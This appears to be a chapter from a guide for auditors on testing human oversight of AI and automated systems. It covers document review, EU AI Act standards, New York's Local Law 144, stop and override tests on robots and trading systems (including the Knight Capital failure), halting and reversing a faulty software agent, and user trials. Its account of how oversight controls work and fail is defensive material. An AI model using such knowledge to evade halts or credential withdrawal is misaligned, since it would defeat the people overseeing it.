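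The employer writes the remaining documents. Role descriptions set out who reviews the outputs, and training records show what those people learned and when. An escalation procedure gives the contact for a reviewer who suspects a fault. A schedule of delegated authority lists the decisions each post may take, such as refusing a dismissal or halting the software at every site.

Comparing these documents often reveals more than reading each one alone, and an auditor can do it without observing any reviews. At a warehouse, for example, comparing the vendor's manual with the role description might show that the reviewer is a temporary clerk without access to personnel files. The training records might show that she approved her first dismissal in March but took the course in April. Perhaps only a director at head office may halt the tool, and the escalation procedure lists a help desk that closes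 at five, although the warehouse runs all night.

The same method works for the robot cell. If the manual gives a stopping time of 0.4 seconds for parts of up to 10 kilograms, but production records show that the arm now lifts 25-kilogram parts, nobody knows how long the operator has to react.

Documents can prove that an oversight arrangement is defective, but they are much weaker evidence that it works. For example, a signed schedule may give managers the authority to refuse a dismissal, but they may be afraid to use it because the last manager who did was punished.

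### The Spanish agency's list and questionnaire

The guide to human oversight by AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, contains one of the most detailed lists of such documents. It names 32 that could help show compliance with Article 14 and assigns each to the provider, the deployer or both.

| Measure | Documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development for effective oversight | 16 | Provider 8, deployer 8 |
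| Human-machine interface | 8 | Provider 8 |
| Governance model | 3 | Provider 1, deployer 1, both 1 |
| Forced errors | 1 | Provider 1 |
| Human in or on the loop | 4 | Provider 2, deployer 2 |

The first 24 documents cover eight subjects, such as risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, with three documents for each. The deployer writes down its requirements, the provider writes a manual on how the system meets them, and a second manual explains how to monitor the subject on screen. These documents matter to an overseer, who can't judge an output without knowing how accurate the system is. But they make up three quarters of the list and mainly cover what other articles of the Act already require.

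Of the remaining eight, the warehouse auditor would look first at the deployer's statement of the software's level of autonomy and the deployer's procedure for overseeing software at that level, then at the provider's description of how to interrupt the system.

All 32 documents set out requirements, instructions or arrangements, and none records results. Elsewhere the guide recommends activities that would produce results, such as assessing staff after training and logging both the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. It also recommends that the deployer analyse how users respond to deliberate errors, but the only listed document about these errors is a manual for the function that introduces them. The omission is partly excusable because the list is meant to support technical documentation, which the provider must draw up before the system reaches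 the market. However, the deployer alone is meant to write 11 of the documents, and an employer could complete all 11 without learning whether its reviewers ever catch a mistake.

For self-assessment, the guide refers to a separate questionnaire, which AESIA (2025) explains in a manual. The questionnaire is a set of spreadsheets, one for each of twelve requirements, including human oversight. Each sheet pairs recommended measures with the paragraphs of the law they serve. For each pair, the company enters how difficult the measure would be to apply and chooses one of eight "maturity levels":

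- L1: neither documented nor implemented
- L2: documentation under way, not implemented
- L3: documented, not implemented
- L4: documented, implementation under way
- L5: documented and implemented
- L6: implemented, not documented
- L7: implemented, documentation under way
- L8: not necessary for this system

The spreadsheet then generates an entry for a work plan. Choosing any level, even L1, also marks the measure as "already diagnosed", so a company can complete the diagnosis without complying with anything.

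This seems sensible as a planning tool. It separates what a company has written down from what it has done, and L6 gives credit to a firm with good practice and poor paperwork. But no level records whether a measure works. A firm could truthfully enter L5 for training all its reviewers on automation bias, even if they then approved every wrongful dismissal they were given. L8 also needs care because the company itself judges a measure unnecessary. In the Spanish regulatory sandbox, the supervised pilot for which the tool was built, officials evaluated any alternative measures that companies proposed. A firm that downloads the spreadsheet has nobody to do that, so an auditor should ask for the reasoning behind every L8.

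### Checklists and empirical tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper that offers arguments but no new data, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain why this problem affects checklists in general. They imagine an auditor turning Article 14 into a checklist: the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and a stop button exists. Such a list is inexpensive and fits the way auditors already work. But the purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risk, and an organisation can tick every item even when its oversight does not reduce any.

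Adding more items to a checklist doesn't solve the problem. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible requirements are endless and each can be more or less specific. A list could cover the overseer's skills, then the length of her shift, then the breaks within it. It would also need a rule for when to repeat the assessment.

The alternative is to test whether oversight works. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups different explanations of the same output. These tests provide direct evidence, but they require people who know how to run user studies. A result from one setting may not hold in another, and a software update or a change of staff may make it out of date. Some questions, such as which style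 of explanation helps most, may take many studies to answer reliably.

The lack of agreed standards limits both methods. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so overseers may have no correct answer to find. Langer and colleagues also warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant if the company is allowed to justify it afterwards as the best one possible. Small businesses, by contrast, may be too unsure of the rules to use AI at all because they have no compliance department.

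They call combining the two methods the obvious solution, and suggest as an example that an empirical test could follow when a checklist gives unclear results. Combining them is right, but unclear results are a doubtful trigger. A firm with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers, the case they worry about most, would get a very clear result by ticking every box, and so would never be tested.

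At least for decisions as serious as dismissal, it would be better for auditors to report any missing checklist item as a finding and to test reviewers only once the list is complete. There is little point in measuring how many leave-related mistakes reviewers catch if none of them has access to leave records. Once they have access, the measurement is worth doing. The checklist can also help auditors decide when to repeat a test, because it records the software version and the reviewers' names. If either changes, auditors should reconsider the old result.

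How much work testing takes depends a good deal on who needs the result. The warehouse firm in the earlier example would need 116 planted errors to check its four reviewers separately. At 15 minutes each, these would take 29 hours to review, compared with the 250 hours that one month's caseload should take. Someone must also write realistic cases and analyse the answers, but the firm doesn't need the result to hold anywhere else. A vendor that sells the same software to two hundred employers needs a result that holds across workplaces, so the objection about context is serious for the vendor.

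### Self-assessment by the provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of recruitment or dismissal software normally assesses its own product. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for high-risk systems in employment. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the product meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. No outside body takes part, though authorities can demand the documentation later.

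A CE marking on dismissal software is therefore the vendor's own conclusion that the product, as supplied, meets the requirements. The marking does not cover whether an employer has given its reviewers enough time or authority, which falls under Article 26.

An outside assessor is more likely for the robot cell, which can be high-risk only if it needs a third-party conformity assessment.

Harmonised standards give self-assessment more structure. When a provider complies with a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the law.

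The first of these standards, prEN 18286 on quality management, failed to win approval at the public enquiry stage. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that when the enquiry closed at the end of January, the draft had fallen short on both criteria, the number of national members in favour and the share of population they represent. Approval would have allowed the draft to skip the formal vote and left any comments for the next version, under an exceptional fast track that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had adopted in October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled five days in London in early March to settle disputes over how to resolve them.

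The standard then went through the formal vote that the fast track was supposed to avoid. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The earlier failed vote helped critics of the draft because the committee had to deal with their comments before publication.

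EN 18286 is a standard for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it especially with Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions that it also addresses measures on human oversight. A vendor may well need procedures for designing those measures, but a vendor that follows good procedures can still ship a confusing screen. The separate European standard covering human oversight is still a draft. An auditor who sees a claim of conformity with EN 18286 should check in the annex which articles the presumption of conformity covers.

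### Certificates for management systems

Employers and vendors can also pay an independent certification body to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems. Under those rules, auditors first study the organisation's documents, then examine how it applies them. They return every year and carry out a full reassessment in the third.

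An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is better evidence than a self-completed spreadsheet, because an outside auditor has examined a sample of the organisation's work. It does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why it asked for EN 18286. In February 2026 ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC were considering ISO/IEC 42001 for direct adoption as a European standard, but not as a harmonised one under the Act. Adoption would add "EN" to the standard's number, but that prefix alone would not give it legal weight.

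A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even when a manager's override of an AI system fails. Suppose a personnel manager rejects a software recommendation to dismiss an employee on protected leave, but payroll ends the employment anyway. The certificate would show that a certification body found a working system for assigning responsibilities and correcting problems, within a stated scope and at the time of its visits. Readers could not tell from it whether this override took effect, whether the manager had opened the leave record, or whether the auditors had examined any overrides. Even if the auditors had found this failure, they might have recorded a nonconformity, accepted a plan to correct it and left the certificate in place.

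An auditor can learn more from a certificate by asking for the documents behind it. The certificate's scope may cover the company's software development but not its personnel department. The statement of applicability lists which of the standard's controls the company has adopted and why it left out others. Audit reports, if the company will share them, show what the certification body sampled.

### New York City's Local Law 144

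New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The Local Law 144 audit compares selection rates between groups and does not examine human oversight. As AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* explains, it divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75, but the calculation does not show whether a recruiter noticed or corrected the gap. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how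 to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data from different jobs and even employers, which blurs differences between positions.

Human involvement also determines which tools the law covers. The definition in the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) includes only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one modest consideration among several does not need a bias audit.

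Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, having a human at the end of the process does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. In New York, the employer decides for itself how much its recruiters rely on the score, and the law doesn't require it to publish evidence for that decision. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the main study of compliance, called this "almost unlimited discretion", as quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

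For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily all break the law. Some may have used no tool of the kind the law covers, and others may have decided that their recruiters' role put their tool outside the law. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

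Gerchick et al. (2025) later searched for all public audits up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Neither study can give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one compliance problem among 32 companies it reviewed, while the state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to both AI Audits USA and RiskTemplate's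 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Two public bodies reviewed the same companies under the same law and reached very different results, which shows how much a document review depends on the reviewer. The breaches were only potential, and one company can account for several, so the comparison doesn't mean that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law.

Reading documents more carefully would solve only part of the problem. The city had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. When an employer claims that the law does not cover a tool because its recruiters exercise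 judgement, an auditor should ask for the dated document recording that conclusion, and then for actual cases in which other factors outweighed the tool's score.

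## Tests of stop, override and reversal controls

If a manual lists a stopping time of 0.4 seconds for a robot arm, an auditor can have someone press the stop button and measure how long the arm keeps moving. This tests the control separately from the person who will have to use it. The auditor checks whether the control exists, whether its user can reach it, how fast it works, whether it works under full load and after another part has failed, and whether the system stays stopped.

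The same questions apply to an override on a screen. For the dismissal software, a tester should repeat the payroll check with a rejected dummy case on the busiest day of the month, from every account that reviewers use, and with the link between the software and payroll cut. She should check again the next morning, because an overnight data transfer may overwrite the manager's decision with the software's recommendation.

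### Emergency stops on machinery

Machinery has some of the most detailed rules for stop controls. ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The edition ISO (2015) published is still current, though BSI's *ISO 13850:2015* (2015) lists it as under review. Its general requirements are easy to turn into tests of the robot cell.

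| Requirement | Test on the robot cell |
|---|---|
| A single human action starts the emergency stop | Press each button once, from where an operator would stand |
| The stop is available at all times and overrides other functions in every operating mode | Repeat the test in automatic, manual and maintenance modes |
| Dangerous movement ends without creating new hazards | Stop the arm at full speed with its heaviest part, and check that the gripper keeps hold |
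| The stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and no start command works before then | Press "start" while the stop is active |
| Resetting the stop does not start the machine | Release the button and watch the arm |

ISO also requires a design that lets the operator press the stop button without first weighing the consequences. An operator may have less than a second to act, and he has a reason to hesitate if he knows that a sudden stop could drop a part on a colleague. The auditor can also ask what happens after an unnecessary stop, since an operator may hesitate if restarting the line takes two hours and his supervisor will want to know why he pressed the button.

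Under the standard, an emergency stop complements guards and automatic safety functions and may not replace them. A cell that relies only on the operator's button therefore has a design fault, even if the button works.

Pressing a stop button a few times reveals little about how often it will fail. If it works on all 20 presses, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 14% of the time. Designers therefore calculate reliability, commonly under ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from performance level a (the lowest) to e. Level d requires an average probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running. Confirming that by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million machine hours without a dangerous failure.

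The calculation uses the circuit's structure, failure data for its components, the share of faults the circuit detects itself, and protection against a single cause that disables two channels at once. An auditor can check these inputs and then introduce a fault. For example, if the stop button has two separate circuits, a technician disconnects one. The arm should still stop, and a circuit that monitors itself should then prevent a restart until someone repairs the fault.

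ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as supplied by the manufacturer, and part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The manufacturer can't test everything that a particular factory adds, so an auditor who has evidence that the robot conforms to part 1 still needs test results for the cell.

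### The Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The amending law of July 2026 removed machinery from the AI Act's direct technical duties for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act by 2 August 2028. Until that act applies, an auditor should take the criteria for the robot cell's stop button from machinery law, not from Article 14 of the AI Act.

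Under the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless pallet truck in a warehouse, may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A tester can switch the function off and see whether the truck keeps driving.

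Under the regulation, the truck must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders, so preventing a collision doesn't depend on the supervisor. The truck has to run inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

Machinery that a driver steers by remote control must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A tester can trigger most of these conditions directly. For instance, switching off the transmitter should stop the machine without any further action.

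### How far away a safeguard must stand

A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a machine when someone breaks one of them. It protects people only if the machine comes to rest before they reach it, so it has to stand far enough away. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate the distance. The long-standing form of its formula is

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum separation distance between the hazard zone and the point where the safeguard detects a person. K is the speed at which the person's body approaches. T is the overall system response time, from the moment the sensor reacts until the danger has ended. C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can pass the safeguard before the sensor reacts.

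Suppose a light curtain protects an opening in the fence around the robot cell and detects any object at least 30 mm wide. The curtain and its controls react in 0.05 seconds and the arm needs another 0.4 seconds to stop, so T is 0.45 seconds. The 2010 edition of the standard sets C for such a curtain at 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm. It starts with a hand speed of 2,000 mm per second, which gives 1,028 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second:

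S = 1,600 × 0.45 + 128 = 848 mm

If worn brakes or heavier parts increase the arm's stopping time to 0.6 seconds, the required distance rises to 1,168 mm and the curtain is 320 mm too close. It would still pass a test in which someone breaks a beam and the arm stops. The auditor therefore has to measure the stopping time with the heaviest part the cell now handles, and compare the distance this requires with the curtain's actual distance.

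The current edition from ISO (2024) replaces C with D_DS, the "reaching distance associated with a protective device", and provides for supplemental distance factors. In *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the safety equipment maker Pilz describes the new calculation as more complex. An auditor can use the older formula to understand the principle and make a rough check, but should assess a new cell under the current edition.

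Both the formula and the test depend on assumptions about how people behave. ISO does not consider running, jumping or falling, so a worker who trips towards the arm may reach it before it stops. Someone may also walk through the curtain and be standing inside the cell when a colleague resets it. If a whole person can fit inside, the standard requires additional measures against an unexpected restart. Unless the cell detects people inside it, the designer must also place the safeguard so that nobody inside can get around it to reach the reset or start button. A tester should check this by trying to reach both buttons from inside the cell.

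### The same reasoning for any override

A light curtain reacts without anyone making a decision. When a person has to intervene, the calculation must include that person's time:

time before harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to halt

The auditor can measure how long a control takes to work, and much of the time a person needs to use it, without testing anyone's judgement. Subtracting both from the time before harm occurs gives the time left to notice the fault and decide what to do.

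Suppose reviewers approve a group of dismissals at 4 p.m. and the letters go out at 8 p.m. Reaching the vendor takes half an hour, and the vendor needs another 90 minutes to halt the software at every site. That leaves the firm two hours to notice a problem and decide to stop the letters. Two hours may be enough on a weekday, but if the reviewers approve the dismissals on a Saturday and nobody looks at the results until Monday, even an instant stop would come too late.

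The firm could delay the letters by two working days, which would probably be simpler than finding staff to watch the software at weekends. It could also set an automatic limit that holds every letter once the day's dismissals exceed ten, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

### Kill functions in electronic trading

A trading firm usually can't delay its orders for two days, and its programs may send thousands of them before a person has understood the first alert. Many of these programs don't use AI, but regulators have faced the same problem of stopping an automated system in time.

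*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", and Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* dates the current provision from 3 January 2018. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Otherwise staff could not cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling everyone else's.

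An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Once someone accepts it, the firm has made a trade, and the kill function can't undo it, so the regulation also requires arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. Firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and this orderly shutdown is a trading system's equivalent of a safe state.

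Several other provisions shorten the time a firm needs to respond. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms must periodically test how staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A limit on repeated executions must disable the trading system after a set number, and the system stays disabled until a designated staff member re-enables it.

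Every year the firm assesses its own systems. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, the firm must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It runs these tests without affecting live trading.

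The requirement to test at double the peak load is useful well beyond trading. A cancel command that usually works may get stuck behind thousands of other messages when the system is busy, which is when the firm is most likely to need it. But the regulation does not specify how many seconds "immediately" allows, so an auditor still needs the firm's own threshold.

The US market access rule, 15c3-5, focuses on preventing bad orders from reaching the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. Brokers need controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have direct and exclusive control over these systems, with limited exceptions, and to review their effectiveness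 regularly.

A brokerage firm's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulatory body, asks firms whether they test those controls and how they use the tests for the certification. An auditor can ask the same questions when any executive states that people remain in charge of an AI system.

### Knight Capital

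On 1 August 2012, a malfunctioning order router at the US broker Knight Capital sent unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually detailed account of how the firm failed to stop the router. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight had stopped using the router's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 the company moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded, and did not retest whether Power Peg would still stop once it had filled an order. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code used a setting that had once activated Power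 Peg, so on the eighth server that setting started the old function. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff had some warning. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up on a risk monitor, but the monitor did not generate automatic alerts or display the applicable limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account that received the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block further orders.

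The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran, though the final amount also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Cancelling open orders sooner would have limited the loss but would not have reversed trades already made. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

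Knight had reviewed its controls before the incident. In its first assessment under the market access rule, it mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. Neither that assessment nor later reviews considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to identify them. The SEC's view was that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

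Any audit of stop controls can share a flaw with Knight's reviews, because testing existing controls cannot reveal a missing one. The auditor should first list the ways the system could fail, then ask what would stop each failure and test that control. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

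The attempted repair shows why a firm should test its procedure for returning to an earlier software version. Technicians often treat the old code as the safe option, but here it contained the fault.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, according to an SEC press release (2013). The chief executive's certification for 2012 said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error but found that it breached the rule.

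### Software agents that send messages and change records

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with access to other systems. Suppose the warehouse firm has an agent that reads timecards, updates payroll records and e-mails employees about absences. One morning at 9:00, it starts treating parental leave as unexcused absence. Someone halts it at 9:20, after it has changed 300 payroll records and sent 120 e-mails.

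Stopping the agent prevents further e-mails but does not recall those it has already sent. The firm can restore the payroll records and send a correction to the 120 employees, but some will already have read that they face disciplinary action. An audit therefore needs separate tests for stopping and reversing, which the draft European standard on human oversight also lists separately. Auditors can run all of the following tests on a copy of the firm's systems, with invented employees and test mailboxes.

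1. **Halt tasks in progress.** The tester stops the agent halfway through a task, for example after it has removed someone from one shift but before it has added them to another. The system should either finish the change or cancel it, and record which it did. Tasks waiting in a queue should not start, and any other agents that this one has launched should stop as well. The tester then restarts the server, because some scheduling software automatically relaunches programs that have ended. The rule for emergency stops, that a reset must not start the machine, makes a good criterion here too.

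2. **Withdraw credentials.** Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an agent use other systems. Withdrawing them can block an agent that doesn't respond to a halt command. But some systems accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account. The tester should therefore try every old credential on every connected system and note when the last one stops working. The agent also needs its own account. If it uses the personnel manager's login, withdrawing access locks her out too, and the logs can't show which changes were hers.

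3. **Restore records.** Suppose payroll clerks make 40 legitimate changes between nine o'clock and eleven, when the firm begins to repair the damage. Restoring the nine o'clock backup would remove the agent's 300 changes, but it would also erase the clerks' 40. A successful test removes only the agent's changes. The tester also has to check the systems that received copies, since a corrected payroll record won't help an employee if the bank has already received the wrong payment file.

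4. **Record irreversible actions.** The agent's software should log each message before sending it and then log whether the sending succeeded. If it logs messages only afterwards, a halt between the two steps could leave a message that nobody knows about. The tester halts the agent while it is sending and compares the log with the test mailboxes. After a real incident, the firm would need this list to know whom to contact.

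The number of irreversible actions depends on how fast the agent works and how long it runs after the fault begins. An agent that sends six e-mails a minute sends 120 in 20 minutes. If withdrawing its credentials takes five minutes, it can send another 30 after someone decides to stop it. A firm that considers this too many could require approval before each message, or apply the trading rule and disable the agent after ten messages until a designated person re-enables it.

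### Controls that nobody uses

A control can pass all these tests and still fail to prevent harm because nobody uses it. A tester knows when to press the button, but an operator has to recognise that the arm's movement is wrong, and may doubt that judgement if the last three alarms were false. A manager may know how to halt the dismissal software at every site but wait for a director's permission. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed even though the model had switches that could cut off the motor pushing its nose down.

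Control tests on the robot cell can show that the button works and that the operator has 0.8 seconds to notice a fault and press it. To find out whether operators can react that quickly, an auditor has to put them at the fence and create an unexpected fault.

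## Trials with users in medicine, nuclear power and aviation

Makers of medical devices, nuclear control rooms and aircraft have for decades run larger versions of the test that puts an operator at the fence and creates an unexpected fault. A mistake at the controls in these sectors can kill people, so regulators want evidence about the people who use a machine as well as about the machine.

The trials differ in scale but use the same method. The designers list the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm. They recruit people who resemble the future users and simulate the conditions those users will work in, including equipment failures. They decide in advance what counts as success, and afterwards they investigate every failure until they understand its cause. Leaving out one of these steps can make the rest useless. For example, engineers who act as test operators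 for the robot cell they built already know which faults to expect.

### Medical devices

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for this work on medical devices. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, calls it a general blueprint that regulators outside the US widely accept. The manufacturer describes the users, their tasks and their surroundings, then works out which errors could lead to harm and in what circumstances. It runs "formative" evaluations of early designs to find weaknesses while the design can still change, then a "summative" evaluation of the finished product.

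Both the standard and US guidance use the term "use error" rather than "user error". This leaves the investigation to determine whether the person or the design was at fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detailed, non-binding advice in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA revised it on 3 August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) found no fundamental change in what the agency expects from the final trial, which it calls a validation test. According to Research Collective, another consultancy, the FDA updated the definitions and removed an outline for test reports, which is now in separate guidance from May 2026.

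The FDA considers severity a better guide than probability for choosing which tasks to test, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. By the same reasoning, checking the leave record is a critical task for a reviewer of dismissals even if the software misreads leave only twice a year.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. Nurses and patients who operate the same pump therefore need separate samples. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

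Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait before the test, because people forget what they learn. An hour is sometimes enough, but some tests need a day or more. A vendor that tested dismissal software on managers who had just finished a two-day course would learn little about how clerks would use it after a 20-minute video. The test should also include whatever makes the real work difficult, such as dim light, interruptions or several alarms at once. Participants must not "think aloud" as they work, because people don't do so on the job, although the practice is useful in earlier tests.

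Observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it causes harm. They then interview the participant about each one. Even a participant who made no errors may point out a screen that nearly misled her. The interviews can't replace observation, though, because people may make several errors without noticing any.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a device delivers fluid through a tube into a patient. Three participants start flushing the tube before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who did the task correctly mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the mistake.

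In a second example, several people don't disinfect their finger before a blood glucose test. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say it's "just not how I do it". A new screen probably wouldn't change that, and the meter's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so the FDA would accept the risk. An auditor at the warehouse can make the same distinction. A reviewer who can't find the leave record needs a better screen, but one who knows where it is and never opens it may need more time, different incentives or a different job.

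If a manufacturer responds to a serious failure with more training or a clearer manual, the FDA wants test data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level. This rule would be worth copying in workplace audits, where extra training on automation bias is easy to promise and few people would check whether it helped.

### What 15 participants can reveal

Suppose a confusing label misleads one user in ten. Each participant then has a 90% chance of avoiding the problem, and the chance that all 15 avoid it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 21%. The chance that the problem shows up at least once is therefore

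1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%

The result depends heavily on how common the problem is.

| Users whom the problem affects | Chance of seeing it among 15 participants | Chance among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 26% |

If a vendor sells dismissal software to 200 employers with four reviewers each, a problem that misleads one reviewer in ten will mislead about 80 of them. A trial with 15 participants has about a one in five chance of missing the problem. Even if all 15 complete a task without error, the vendor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of users would get it wrong.

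The FDA bases its minimum on an experiment by Faulkner (2003) in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. These averages are higher than the 79% above, partly because they include common problems that almost any sample would find. The known problems are also presumably those that at least one of the 60 people ran into, so any problem that none of them ran into would not have lowered the percentages.

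The formula assumes a random sample of users. If the 10% of reviewers who misread the label all work nights and the vendor recruits only day staff, the trial will miss the problem whether it has 15 participants or 150. Choosing representative participants can therefore matter more than recruiting more of them.

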